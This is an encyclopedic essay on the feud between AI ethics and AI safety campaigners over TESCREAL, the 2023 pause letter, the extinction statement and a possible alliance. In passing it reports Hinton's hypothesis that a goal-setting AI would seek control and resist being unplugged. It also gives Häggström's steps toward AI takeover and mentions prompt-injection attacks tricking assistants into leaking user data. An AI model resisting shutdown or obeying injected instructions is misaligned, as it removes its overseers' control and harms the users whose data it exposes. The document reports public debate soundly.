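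Brennan answers that Yudkowsky was defending an international treaty backed by military force, and that governments have accepted some risk of nuclear war for the sake of other goals since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force, a problem that every supporter of a ban should address.

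Brennan also objects more broadly to Torres's call for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. Brennan notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while 96% do now, and asks what would happen to the premature babies in intensive care. Torres has said that they favour long-term thinking without longtermism, which means caring about climate change and nuclear waste for the sake of future generations without any duty to fill the universe with people. Gebru adds that many cultures outside Europe have thought this way for a long time. This answers the charge that critics of longtermism don't care about the future, but it doesn't answer Brennan's question about premature babies.

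### Testing a system with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI can't be properly tested for safety because it has no specification. This last major claim in the paper doesn't depend on what it says about eugenics. Engineers test a product against a specification, such as the maximum load for a bridge or the disease and dose for a drug. But AGI's builders don't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work", while Goertzel and his co-editor wrote of a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Gebru and Torres illustrate the problem with Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects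 from eating crushed glass to antisemitism.

They connect the same ambition to harms that AI ethics researchers were already studying, including the unchecked datasets that "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about. LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI's filters. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who assumed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models did badly in those languages.

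The obvious reply is that developers do test general-purpose models, for instance by checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon. They learn something when a model fails such a test, but much less when it passes, because the test covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. So Gebru and Torres are right that testing can't certify a system meant to do anything anywhere, but testing such a system is still useful.

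Yudkowsky would agree with most of this. He believes that nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, which is a more pessimistic version of the same complaint. The disagreement is over what to do next. Many safety researchers think that someone will build AGI regardless and that they had better learn to control it, whereas Gebru and Torres want the field to go back to systems built for specific tasks. The ethics side has a point when it objects to the assumption that AGI is inevitable. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use.

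### The fight over the word

Some of the angriest objections came from people who like the future that Torres dislikes. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh are transhumanist sympathisers on the left. In June 2023 they called the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They criticised the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism". Their own politics are a decent counterexample, because a socialist who wants public control of enhancement technology agrees with an Extropian who wants free markets to steer the future about little besides the technology.

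It is still wrong to call the TESCREAL argument a conspiracy theory, because Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public grants and old mailing lists, and their argument doesn't require anyone to have plotted in secret. A better criticism is that the concept has become hard to disprove. Torres counts effective accelerationism as part of the bundle, even though it isn't in the acronym and its followers despise effective altruists, and says that the movement is big enough for a "clash of eschatologies". If both agreement and bitter disagreement count as evidence that two groups belong together, it isn't clear what evidence could exclude a group.

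Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI and is outside the movement, told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many parts of AI's history that don't fit its story. He blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it on its authors, who he said consistently use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept was "relatively new", that people were using it with "growing frequency", and that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder". Torres called the movement racist, dangerous and powerful, and said there was therefore "good reason to be a bit upset".

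Torres is right about how often the framework is used. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, covered the ideologies in his book *Tech Agnostic*, and The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), a scholarly essay, takes up Torres's idea of a secular religion. But frequent use doesn't show that the framework has been scrutinized, and Torres didn't answer Lazar's point about the missing strands of history. In the encyclopedia entry, Torres defends the framework as a way to study the "root causes" of the AGI race, whereas other critics study its consequences. That is a good reason to write the history, but a campaigner who wants to stop a company from training its next model may not need to know why its founders wanted to build one.

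## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

AI safety and AI ethics activists had their first large chance to campaign together in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. "Stochastic Parrots," written in 2020, had objected to the race to build ever larger models, and the letter listed it first among the research it cited. Within days, four of its authors publicly rejected the letter. Two months later, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a much shorter statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the two camps disagreed again.

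### The demand for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. Other AI research could continue. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditing, so that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

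Some of the reasons the pause letter's signatories gave would have suited an AI ethics campaign. They asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda and take over even the fulfilling jobs, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Other reasons came from AI safety. The signatories described labs racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control, and asked whether people should create minds that might replace them. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and wrote that they agreed and that the point was "now".

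The body of the letter doesn't mention longtermism or future generations, and someone who cares only about people alive today could support every demand in it. Critics still connected it with longtermism because of who had organised and signed it. In a footnote, the institute listed eugenics and human cloning as examples of dangerous technologies that society had already halted.

Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, which eventually had 31,810 signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Justin Hendrix reported in Tech Policy Press that the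 institute had to remove forged signatures, including those of Sam Altman and Bill Gates, and that someone had signed as the film character John Wick.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published their answer through DAIR on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported several of the letter's recommendations, including ways to label synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

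They had warned in their paper that fluent text fools people, and they argued that telling millions of newspaper readers about "powerful digital minds" makes the problem worse. They thought regulators should instead deal with "worker exploitation and massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that spreads prejudice and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list.

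They also rejected the idea that society has to "adapt" to whatever the companies build. The race to larger models, they wrote, is not a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run", because people in companies choose it for profit. This position was more radical than the institute's, since a six-month pause implies that the race will resume under better rules, and they questioned whether there should be a race at all.

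Mitchell raised a narrower objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute reasonably answered the same day that regulators could set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Her other complaint, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", was harder to answer with a definition.

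Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended citing the paper. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he told Reuters. But the sentence says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and Bender said that none of the paper's concerns was about AI being too powerful, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The citation therefore fails Tegmark's own test, and the institute had needlessly offended people it might have recruited.

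Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, agreed with parts of the letter but also objected to how the institute had used her work. She had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could make existential threats worse, for instance by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Bender had little sympathy for the safety movement to begin with, but Dori-Hacohen's research belonged to both camps, so her objection is a better sign of how badly the launch went.

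The two sides' demands were more alike than their quarrel suggests. The table includes two points that Gebru added later in 2023, when an audience member at the Truthdig event asked what people sceptical of a pause should support. She said that existing agencies could regulate much of what AI companies do, and that companies should have to prove they hadn't trained on stolen data.

| Subject | Pause letter | "Stochastic Parrots" authors |
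|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A race to build minds that nobody can control | Companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power |
| Larger models | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Transparency and accountability from the companies that build them |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of where content came from | The same |
| Oversight | New regulators, audits and tracking of large computing facilities | Transparency rules, with existing agencies using the powers they have |
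| Injury | Legal liability for harm that AI causes | Accountability for the people and companies that deploy AI |
| Work | Public institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Training data | No demand | Use of people's data only if they opt in |

A joint campaign for watermarks, liability and outside scrutiny would not have required anyone to decide whether GPT-4 was a step towards a mind. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the institute also said that it was concerned about discrimination, concentrated economic power and harm to workers, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. But the letter itself mentions no harm that AI had already done. Torres told Popular Science that the signatories ignored the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done to people such as the Kenyan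 data workers.

### Whether a pause would have helped

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published a separate objection in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, before the DAIR reply came out. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that AI threatens public information, work and safety, but thought the signatories had chosen the wrong version of each problem.

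The signatories feared propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that distributing propaganda was harder than writing it, and that careless use of AI was doing more damage. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than make everyone redundant, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. They worried more about hackers than about losing control of civilisation. Chatbots already leaked confidential details, and hackers might trick a personal assistant built on one into revealing its user's data or shutting down other systems.

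They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to build, but a compressed language model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate products, with different rules for a search engine and a medical adviser. They warned that frightening people about misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy.

The MacBook example is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3 was a generation behind and the institute wanted to restrain only the few companies that could train something beyond GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan were more convincing when they pointed out that a pause does nothing about systems already in use. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale for the whole six months, and an artist whose pictures had been used for training would have gained nothing. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute,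 similarly said that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

Most of these critics also thought the signatories had exaggerated what the technology could do. This criticism has held up worst, because models have improved enormously since GPT-4. The complaints about wages, data and market power did not depend on the models performing poorly.

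### Musk's signature

Headlines called the letter "Musk-backed" or "Musk-signed", which helped its critics. Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018 and was now asking it to pause work. According to PC Gamer, his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute more than €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Dori-Hacohen thought it "pretty rich" that he had signed a warning about propaganda when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it. His new charges for access to Twitter's data were also hindering her research on that subject.

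Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Musk had announced a competing company, xAI, "the next day". He actually announced it in July 2023, more than three months after the letter, although he had registered it in Nevada in early March. Gebru argued that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever he can't control a company that says it is building AGI, as he did when Google bought DeepMind and again when Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

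A pause on training beyond GPT-4 might suit a newcomer, because the leader would have to wait while a new company hired staff, bought chips and caught up. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and it was probably too short for a company starting from nothing. Tegmark, who found the accusation "quite hilarious", said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company".

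Musk's interests tell us very little about what the other signatories wanted, but people could be suspicious of the letter without believing in a plot. In the spring Musk, a major donor to AI safety, warned that the AI race was out of control, and in the summer he publicly joined it. For anyone who already believed, with Gebru and Torres, that the people who fear AGI and the people who build it are often the same, this was a clear example. Musk's involvement also gave ethics researchers who might have considered signing a reason not to, since they would have been lending their names to a campaign that the press had named after him.

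### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told CNN (2023) that he didn't think anyone could stop the progress, because if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. At the start of May he left Google and began giving interviews about the danger that machines might soon become more intelligent than people and take over. When CNN asked him about Gebru's removal from Google, he answered that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his.

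Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was angry about the remark. She had helped to organise Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left Google in 2019; she says the company forced her out, and the company says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said it was "stunning" to hear that harms falling mostly on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers weren't existential. She took the remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups.

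Part of the dispute came from two uses of the word "existential." Bristow and colleagues note that safety researchers use it for risks of human extinction, while ethics researchers also apply it to risks that are existential for a particular person or community. In the first sense, Hinton's remark is nearly a truism, because a biased hiring tool can't cause human extinction. In the second, he was telling people whose lives AI had already damaged that their lives mattered less. Gebru later told Truthdig's audience that Hinton had called her concerns "minuscule" compared with his. That is stronger than what he said, but he had ranked her work below his own on national television, in answer to a question about her dismissal.

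Whittaker's deeper complaint was that Hinton had stayed silent at Google. She said she hadn't seen him at any of the rallies or heard from him when the company began pushing people out, and that silence at such a time means "tacitly endorsing" the punishment of people who raise concerns. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she, too, was upset that he hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power there, especially after Gebru's removal. Hinton had said it's easier to voice your concerns if you leave the company first. Whittaker replied that this was true if "personal ease is your metric", but that employees have more power when they stay and collectively refuse to work.

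Whittaker was less convincing about the danger itself. She said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument didn't depend on consciousness. He thought that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that having more control helps with nearly all of them, which would give it a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Someone can agree with Whittaker about Hinton's record and still accept his argument about the machines, but in public almost everyone sided with one of them on both questions.

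### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

The one-sentence extinction statement gave people much less to object to than the pause letter had. It didn't mention digital minds, set a disputed threshold or include footnotes, and it attracted some signatories from well outside the safety movement, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the philosopher David Chalmers and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors didn't sign. For them, the statement was probably worse than the letter, because the letter had asked Altman to pause work, while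 the statement carried his signature and didn't oblige him to do anything. Gebru complained that OpenAI had told the US Congress that AI needed regulation, then talked about pulling out of the EU when the EU set about regulating it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists answered on the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023). They observed that discussion of extinction risk had gone mainstream that year, reaching 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document, and argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They wrote that the real threat was harms such as wrongful arrests, spreading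 surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

The ethics side published its own statement in June. Scholars from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main annual meeting of their field, wrote that their research had long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that it showed how to design, audit or resist such systems. Gebru signed, as did researchers at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. Another signatory, Alondra Nelson, had been a science adviser in the Biden White House until February. When she shared the statement, she quoted a working group she belonged to, whose members agreed that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention. Some signatories therefore did not object to concern about future risks,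 and the two statements don't contradict each other.

### What became of the pause

*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reported the day after the letter's launch that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded. Anthropic told Fortune (2023) that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" how to make AI safer, but did not offer to pause. When the proposed six months ended in September 2023, none of the leading labs had paused, and no government had ordered them to.

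The ethics critics bear little of the blame for the letter's failure, since the companies were already ignoring it when the DAIR reply appeared. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause, and that each kept going for fear of the others. If so, the campaign needed a way to make all the labs stop at once, and Bender's signature would not have provided one.

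Some people with an ethics background had signed, including Marc Rotenberg, a veteran privacy campaigner. In the same week as the letter, his organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. The request was the closest the letter came to producing joint action, because it pursued the safety movement's aim through the consumer protection law that Kapoor and Narayanan recommended. Other signatories told interviewers that they had mainly wanted policymakers to act faster, whether or not the labs paused.

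The institute could also have used a precedent from Whittaker's side of the argument. In 2018, after protests she helped to lead, Google decided not to renew the Project Maven contract. She explained that a company can't do something if its workers refuse to do it. The safety movement had friends and former colleagues throughout the leading labs in 2023, but the institute addressed its letter to the labs and asked nothing of their employees.

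## Arguments for and against working together

After the pause letter failed, campaigners on both sides had to decide whether to work together. They distrusted the same companies and wanted some of the same laws, which gave them reason to cooperate despite the insults. But they could also conclude that the other side would do more damage as an ally than as a rival. Between 2023 and 2025 many chose to stay apart, for reasons more substantial than personal hostility.

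Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety people hardly ever complained to him about ethics research itself, only about ethics researchers insisting that talk of extinction should stop. Häggström is a mathematician who says his own heart is mostly in AI safety, so he may have heard a milder version of safety people's views. Bristow and colleagues report that safety people have also dismissed ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues".

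### Torres's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The most serious reason ethics critics give for refusing an alliance is that many safety campaigners want to stop AI now so that someone can build it properly later. Torres argued this in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it, and that governments should ban its development worldwide.

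Torres's review of the book is a good test of whether an alliance is possible, because Torres agrees with the book's demand that all efforts to build superintelligence stop. Torres thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, though they don't expect one soon. Torres nevertheless calls the book "propaganda" for the TESCREAL ideologies.

The complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares left out their organisation's long-term goal. They write that "Humanity could still decide not to build it," which most readers will take as a plea never to build it. But in a footnote to a 2024 report, staff at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday" would be "tragic", and that they wanted humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

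Torres also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use "extinction" in an unusual sense. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman successors, and argues that the two men object only to the second. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with Yudkowsky. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In another conversation he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Torres concludes that humans lose whether or not superintelligence is controlled, because an uncontrolled one kills us and a controlled one helps posthumans replace us.

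The footnote confirms the main point, that MIRI wants a conditional ban, but it doesn't support Torres's further claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". The interviews are harder to weigh. Yudkowsky added that sacrificing humanity isn't the choice we face, and while wondering whether people should go on having ordinary human children, he also saw a case for letting existing people refuse brain upgrades. Soares made none of these remarks. Still, plenty of people would want to know that a man asking them to help save humanity would trade it away, even if only in a thought experiment.

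The word "hide" in the review's subtitle is too strong for opinions that Yudkowsky has given in public interviews. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review by Konstantinou, a literary scholar who also rejects transhumanism, more accurately says that Yudkowsky and Soares "downplay" their commitments in order to build a coalition. Coalitions often work this way. A bishop and a shopworkers' union can campaign together against Sunday trading, and nobody accuses the bishop of deceit for leaving religious doctrine out of the leaflets. But if that campaign succeeded, the shopworkers would have their Sundays off and no reason to worry about the bishop's other aims, whereas the allies of Yudkowsky and Soares would have to worry about what the two wanted next.

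### When a pause should end

Campaigners have proposed halting advanced AI development for very different lengths of time. The 2023 letter asked for six months. MIRI would wait until people know how to build superintelligence safely. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded after the letter, lobbies for a treaty that would halt frontier training until "representative oversight can be put in place" and development can continue safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*. Torres wants a permanent ban, as does the protest group Stop AI.

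Torres argues that a ban should be permanent because nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. They quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a guarantee that every new version will be as safe as the last to a perpetual motion machine. If Yampolskiy is right, a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe would never end, provided that whoever judges its safety does so honestly. Torres and MIRI would then want the same policy forever. Torres has reason to fear that people eager for superintelligence would falsely declare it safe, but a later government could also repeal a "permanent" ban. Both bans therefore depend heavily on who gets to decide, and Elmore's condition of representative oversight at least gives the public a part in the decision.

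Allies could also fall out much earlier, over how to use the time a pause gives them. Safety researchers would use it to work on alignment, which supporters of a permanent ban would see as preparation for building the technology they want banned. Some safety researchers doubt that even a century of technical work would be enough, and hope to make people more intelligent first. Konstantinou attributes a similar hope to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that re-engineered descendants might succeed where we can't. Anyone who already suspects the movement of eugenics would strongly object to ending a pause this way.

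In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed plan. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, says he read it after briefly doubting his own scepticism. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They disclose their computing power, stop training new models, and let inspectors check that data centres run only old ones. To deter cheating, each country builds its new data centres within range of the other's missiles, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. Models improve again between 2030 and 2035, and then development stops until researchers understand alignment and the inner workings of models well enough to continue. Meanwhile, the remaining office jobs disappear, robots take over manual work, and people live on something like a basic income.

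Noyon found the missile arrangement the funniest part of the plan, but an ethics campaigner would probably focus on the effect on jobs. The planners call their scenario optimistic, yet the long pause comes after most of the economic damage that the ethics side wants to prevent.

### Whether the warnings sell the product

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object to warnings of extinction from AI, regardless of what the person giving them hopes to build. The book begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such figures are fantasy presented as statistics, and that they distract people while companies profit from other people's work and data.

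They then point to people whom AI has already harmed. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to video of a thief. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match, although the thief in the video was not visibly pregnant. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of their classmates.

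Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign extinction statements are sincere. In a passage quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they write that others exaggerate the danger to attract money, either for their companies, like Musk and Altman, or for their research centres, like Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI. Their slogan is "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." The Religion News Service piece gives the example of a Super Bowl commercial, presumably meant to increase sales, in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

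Bristow and colleagues list the ways that companies benefit from talk of extinction. It makes their products look powerful, which helps them recruit staff and attract investors. It also lets them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance today. Academics and charities that warn of extinction can therefore serve the companies' interests without meaning to.

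The danger may be real even if warning about it is good publicity. Bender and Hanna's claim that nearly all doomers consider AI development "a net good" is wrong about Yudkowsky, Soares and Elmore, who want governments to stop current AI development. Konstantinou suggests taking company bosses at their word when they admit that they might destroy the world. That seems a better basis for a campaign than deciding that they are bluffing, since there is good reason to regulate them either way.

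A more modest version of the objection still holds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably helping the companies "by accidentally hyping their wares". Safety campaigners could admit that this happens without giving up their view of the risk, and Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers have asked for this admission. It probably wouldn't satisfy Bender, who in May 2026 was still describing company warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

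### Company ties and shared platforms

Gebru complained in Wired of effective altruism's "alarming levels of influence" in AI, including the grants it used to recruit students at leading universities. Torres was blunter, telling Popular Science in 2023 that longtermists had promoted AGI "as this messianic thing", that billionaires and companies had believed them, and that now they were "freaking out" at the speed of progress. Konstantinou's account supports the claim that longtermists promoted AGI and were believed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to their early investor Thiel.

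People still move from safety organisations into AI companies. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, while writing that companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore replied "Sellout" on Twitter, as *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts. She also accused Yudkowsky and Shapira of selling out when she was Shapira's guest in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that effective altruism, if it survives, will split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry.

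Elmore therefore agrees with ethics campaigners who object to company ties. Their objection is a good reason to avoid some safety groups, but not all of them. Campaigners can check each group's ties by looking at who funds it and where its staff work after they leave.

Even an independent safety group can cause trouble on a shared platform, because audiences tend to assume that everyone on it deserves equal credit. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, called it part of his "descent into doomerism". They might hope to influence a politician like Sanders, and they evidently thought he was believing the wrong story. But if ethics critics stay away, Sanders hears only Tegmark's side. Bristow and colleagues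 think most people on both sides would support joint work in return for reasonable concessions, though they offer no survey evidence.

### Why safety campaigners keep their distance

Safety campaigners find it hard to ally with people who deny that AI will become powerful. A hostile Substack review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been roughly right in 2020 but hasn't been updated since. The complaint is fair, because the models have improved a great deal since late 2024, when Bender and Hanna wrote that a bubble seemed to be near its height.

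The disagreement also affects policy, since a legislator who thinks AI is weak and overhyped has little reason to restrict its development. Safety experts in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* worried that Washington was overreacting to disappointments such as GPT-5, and that this put recent progress on regulation at risk.

Häggström adds that critics rarely say which step of the argument for extinction risk they reject. He sets it out roughly like this:

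- People can build machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world.
- They may do so fairly soon.
- Unless they take great care, such a machine will have goals that conflict with human welfare.

Someone who rejects only the second step, as Torres does, could still support a ban as a precaution. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that their ethics group, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously. They object to the outsized attention given to AGI and superintelligence when "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". Safety campaigners could work with AlgorithmWatch on today's most capable models without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

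Another worry is that talking about present harms blurs the message. Safety campaigners already struggle to explain that the companies aim to build machines that could outmanoeuvre any human, because listeners imagine a better chatbot. Talk of deepfakes and electricity bills may make this harder. Some of the campaigners also want drastic measures, such as a limit on how many advanced chips a private person may own, and people who joined over other issues may leave rather than support them. Matrice, a commenter on EA's forum, warned that a broad coalition could focus on policies that have little to do with extinction. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the public may want AI slowed down for reasons other than fear of extinction.

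Campaigners for a pause replied from experience. One had met the leader of Australia's voice actors' association and found that they agreed on many things, including the need for a government AI safety institute. A coalition can also let each member group print its own leaflets. This doesn't stop support from falling away when the demands become drastic, but being small is also a disadvantage for a movement, even if everyone understands it perfectly.

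Some safety campaigners fear that allies on the left would turn AI into a partisan issue. The Substack reviewer says that *The AI Con* recalls "the world of peak woke", which suggests how a conservative might react to a joint campaign. Bristow and colleagues also fear partisan deadlock, but they see it as a reason to work together. Drawing on research into political conflict, they argue that hostility grows when people sort themselves into groups that agree on everything, and that "surprising validators", people who say in public that the other side is right about something, help to reduce it. Concern about uncontrollable AI already exists on both left and right, so a broad coalition could keep the issue from belonging to either side. If all the allies come from one party, though, AI will become the partisan issue that the campaigners fear.

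The accusation of eugenics is the hardest obstacle to overcome. It is difficult for safety activists to plan a campaign with people who publicly say their ideas descend from forced sterilisation, especially if they became activists because they were afraid of dying. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on EA's forum, argued that critics such as Gebru and Mitchell should be effective altruism's natural allies and deserved as much support as possible after Google's treatment of them. It then quoted Gebru's tweet about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". By mid-2023 some effective altruists were asking whether they should keep turning the other cheek, and at least one raised the possibility of suing over the worst accusations.

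AI safety and AI ethics campaigners can support the same law without trusting each other. Each group can write to the committee separately. They need trust when a legislator offers only part of what they asked for and someone has to decide what to give up.

### The case for an alliance

Elmore argues that a pause suits almost everyone who is worried about AI. She described PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want frontier training to stop, whatever their reason, when replying to a sceptic who disliked plagiarism and job losses but doubted that AI would cause extinction. Its supporters include artists, members of the American actors' union, climate activists and diplomats concerned about poorer countries. Elmore, like most leaders of the PauseAI groups, fears extinction most. She regards the feud between ethics and safety as silly, because one cause can succeed without the other failing.

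Matrice disagrees, arguing that stopping only the largest models would do almost nothing for people whose problems come from existing ones, and that stopping image generators would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. This argument is right about the immediate effects but too pessimistic about the later ones. A pause would not help an illustrator who has already lost work to an image generator, but it would help an actor whom next year's model could replace.

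In spring 2023, a researcher who had worked on solar geoengineering made a more political argument on the EA Forum, that both camps share a battle against a few companies that take risks with other people's lives and are accountable to nobody. Google had pushed out ethics researchers, Microsoft had sacked a whole ethics team, and many of OpenAI's safety staff had left because they thought the company careless. The researcher argued that it hardly matters whether the companies are building a stochastic parrot or a superintelligence, because the same people make the decisions. Much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade, so the researcher saw no reason to treat AI as unstoppable.

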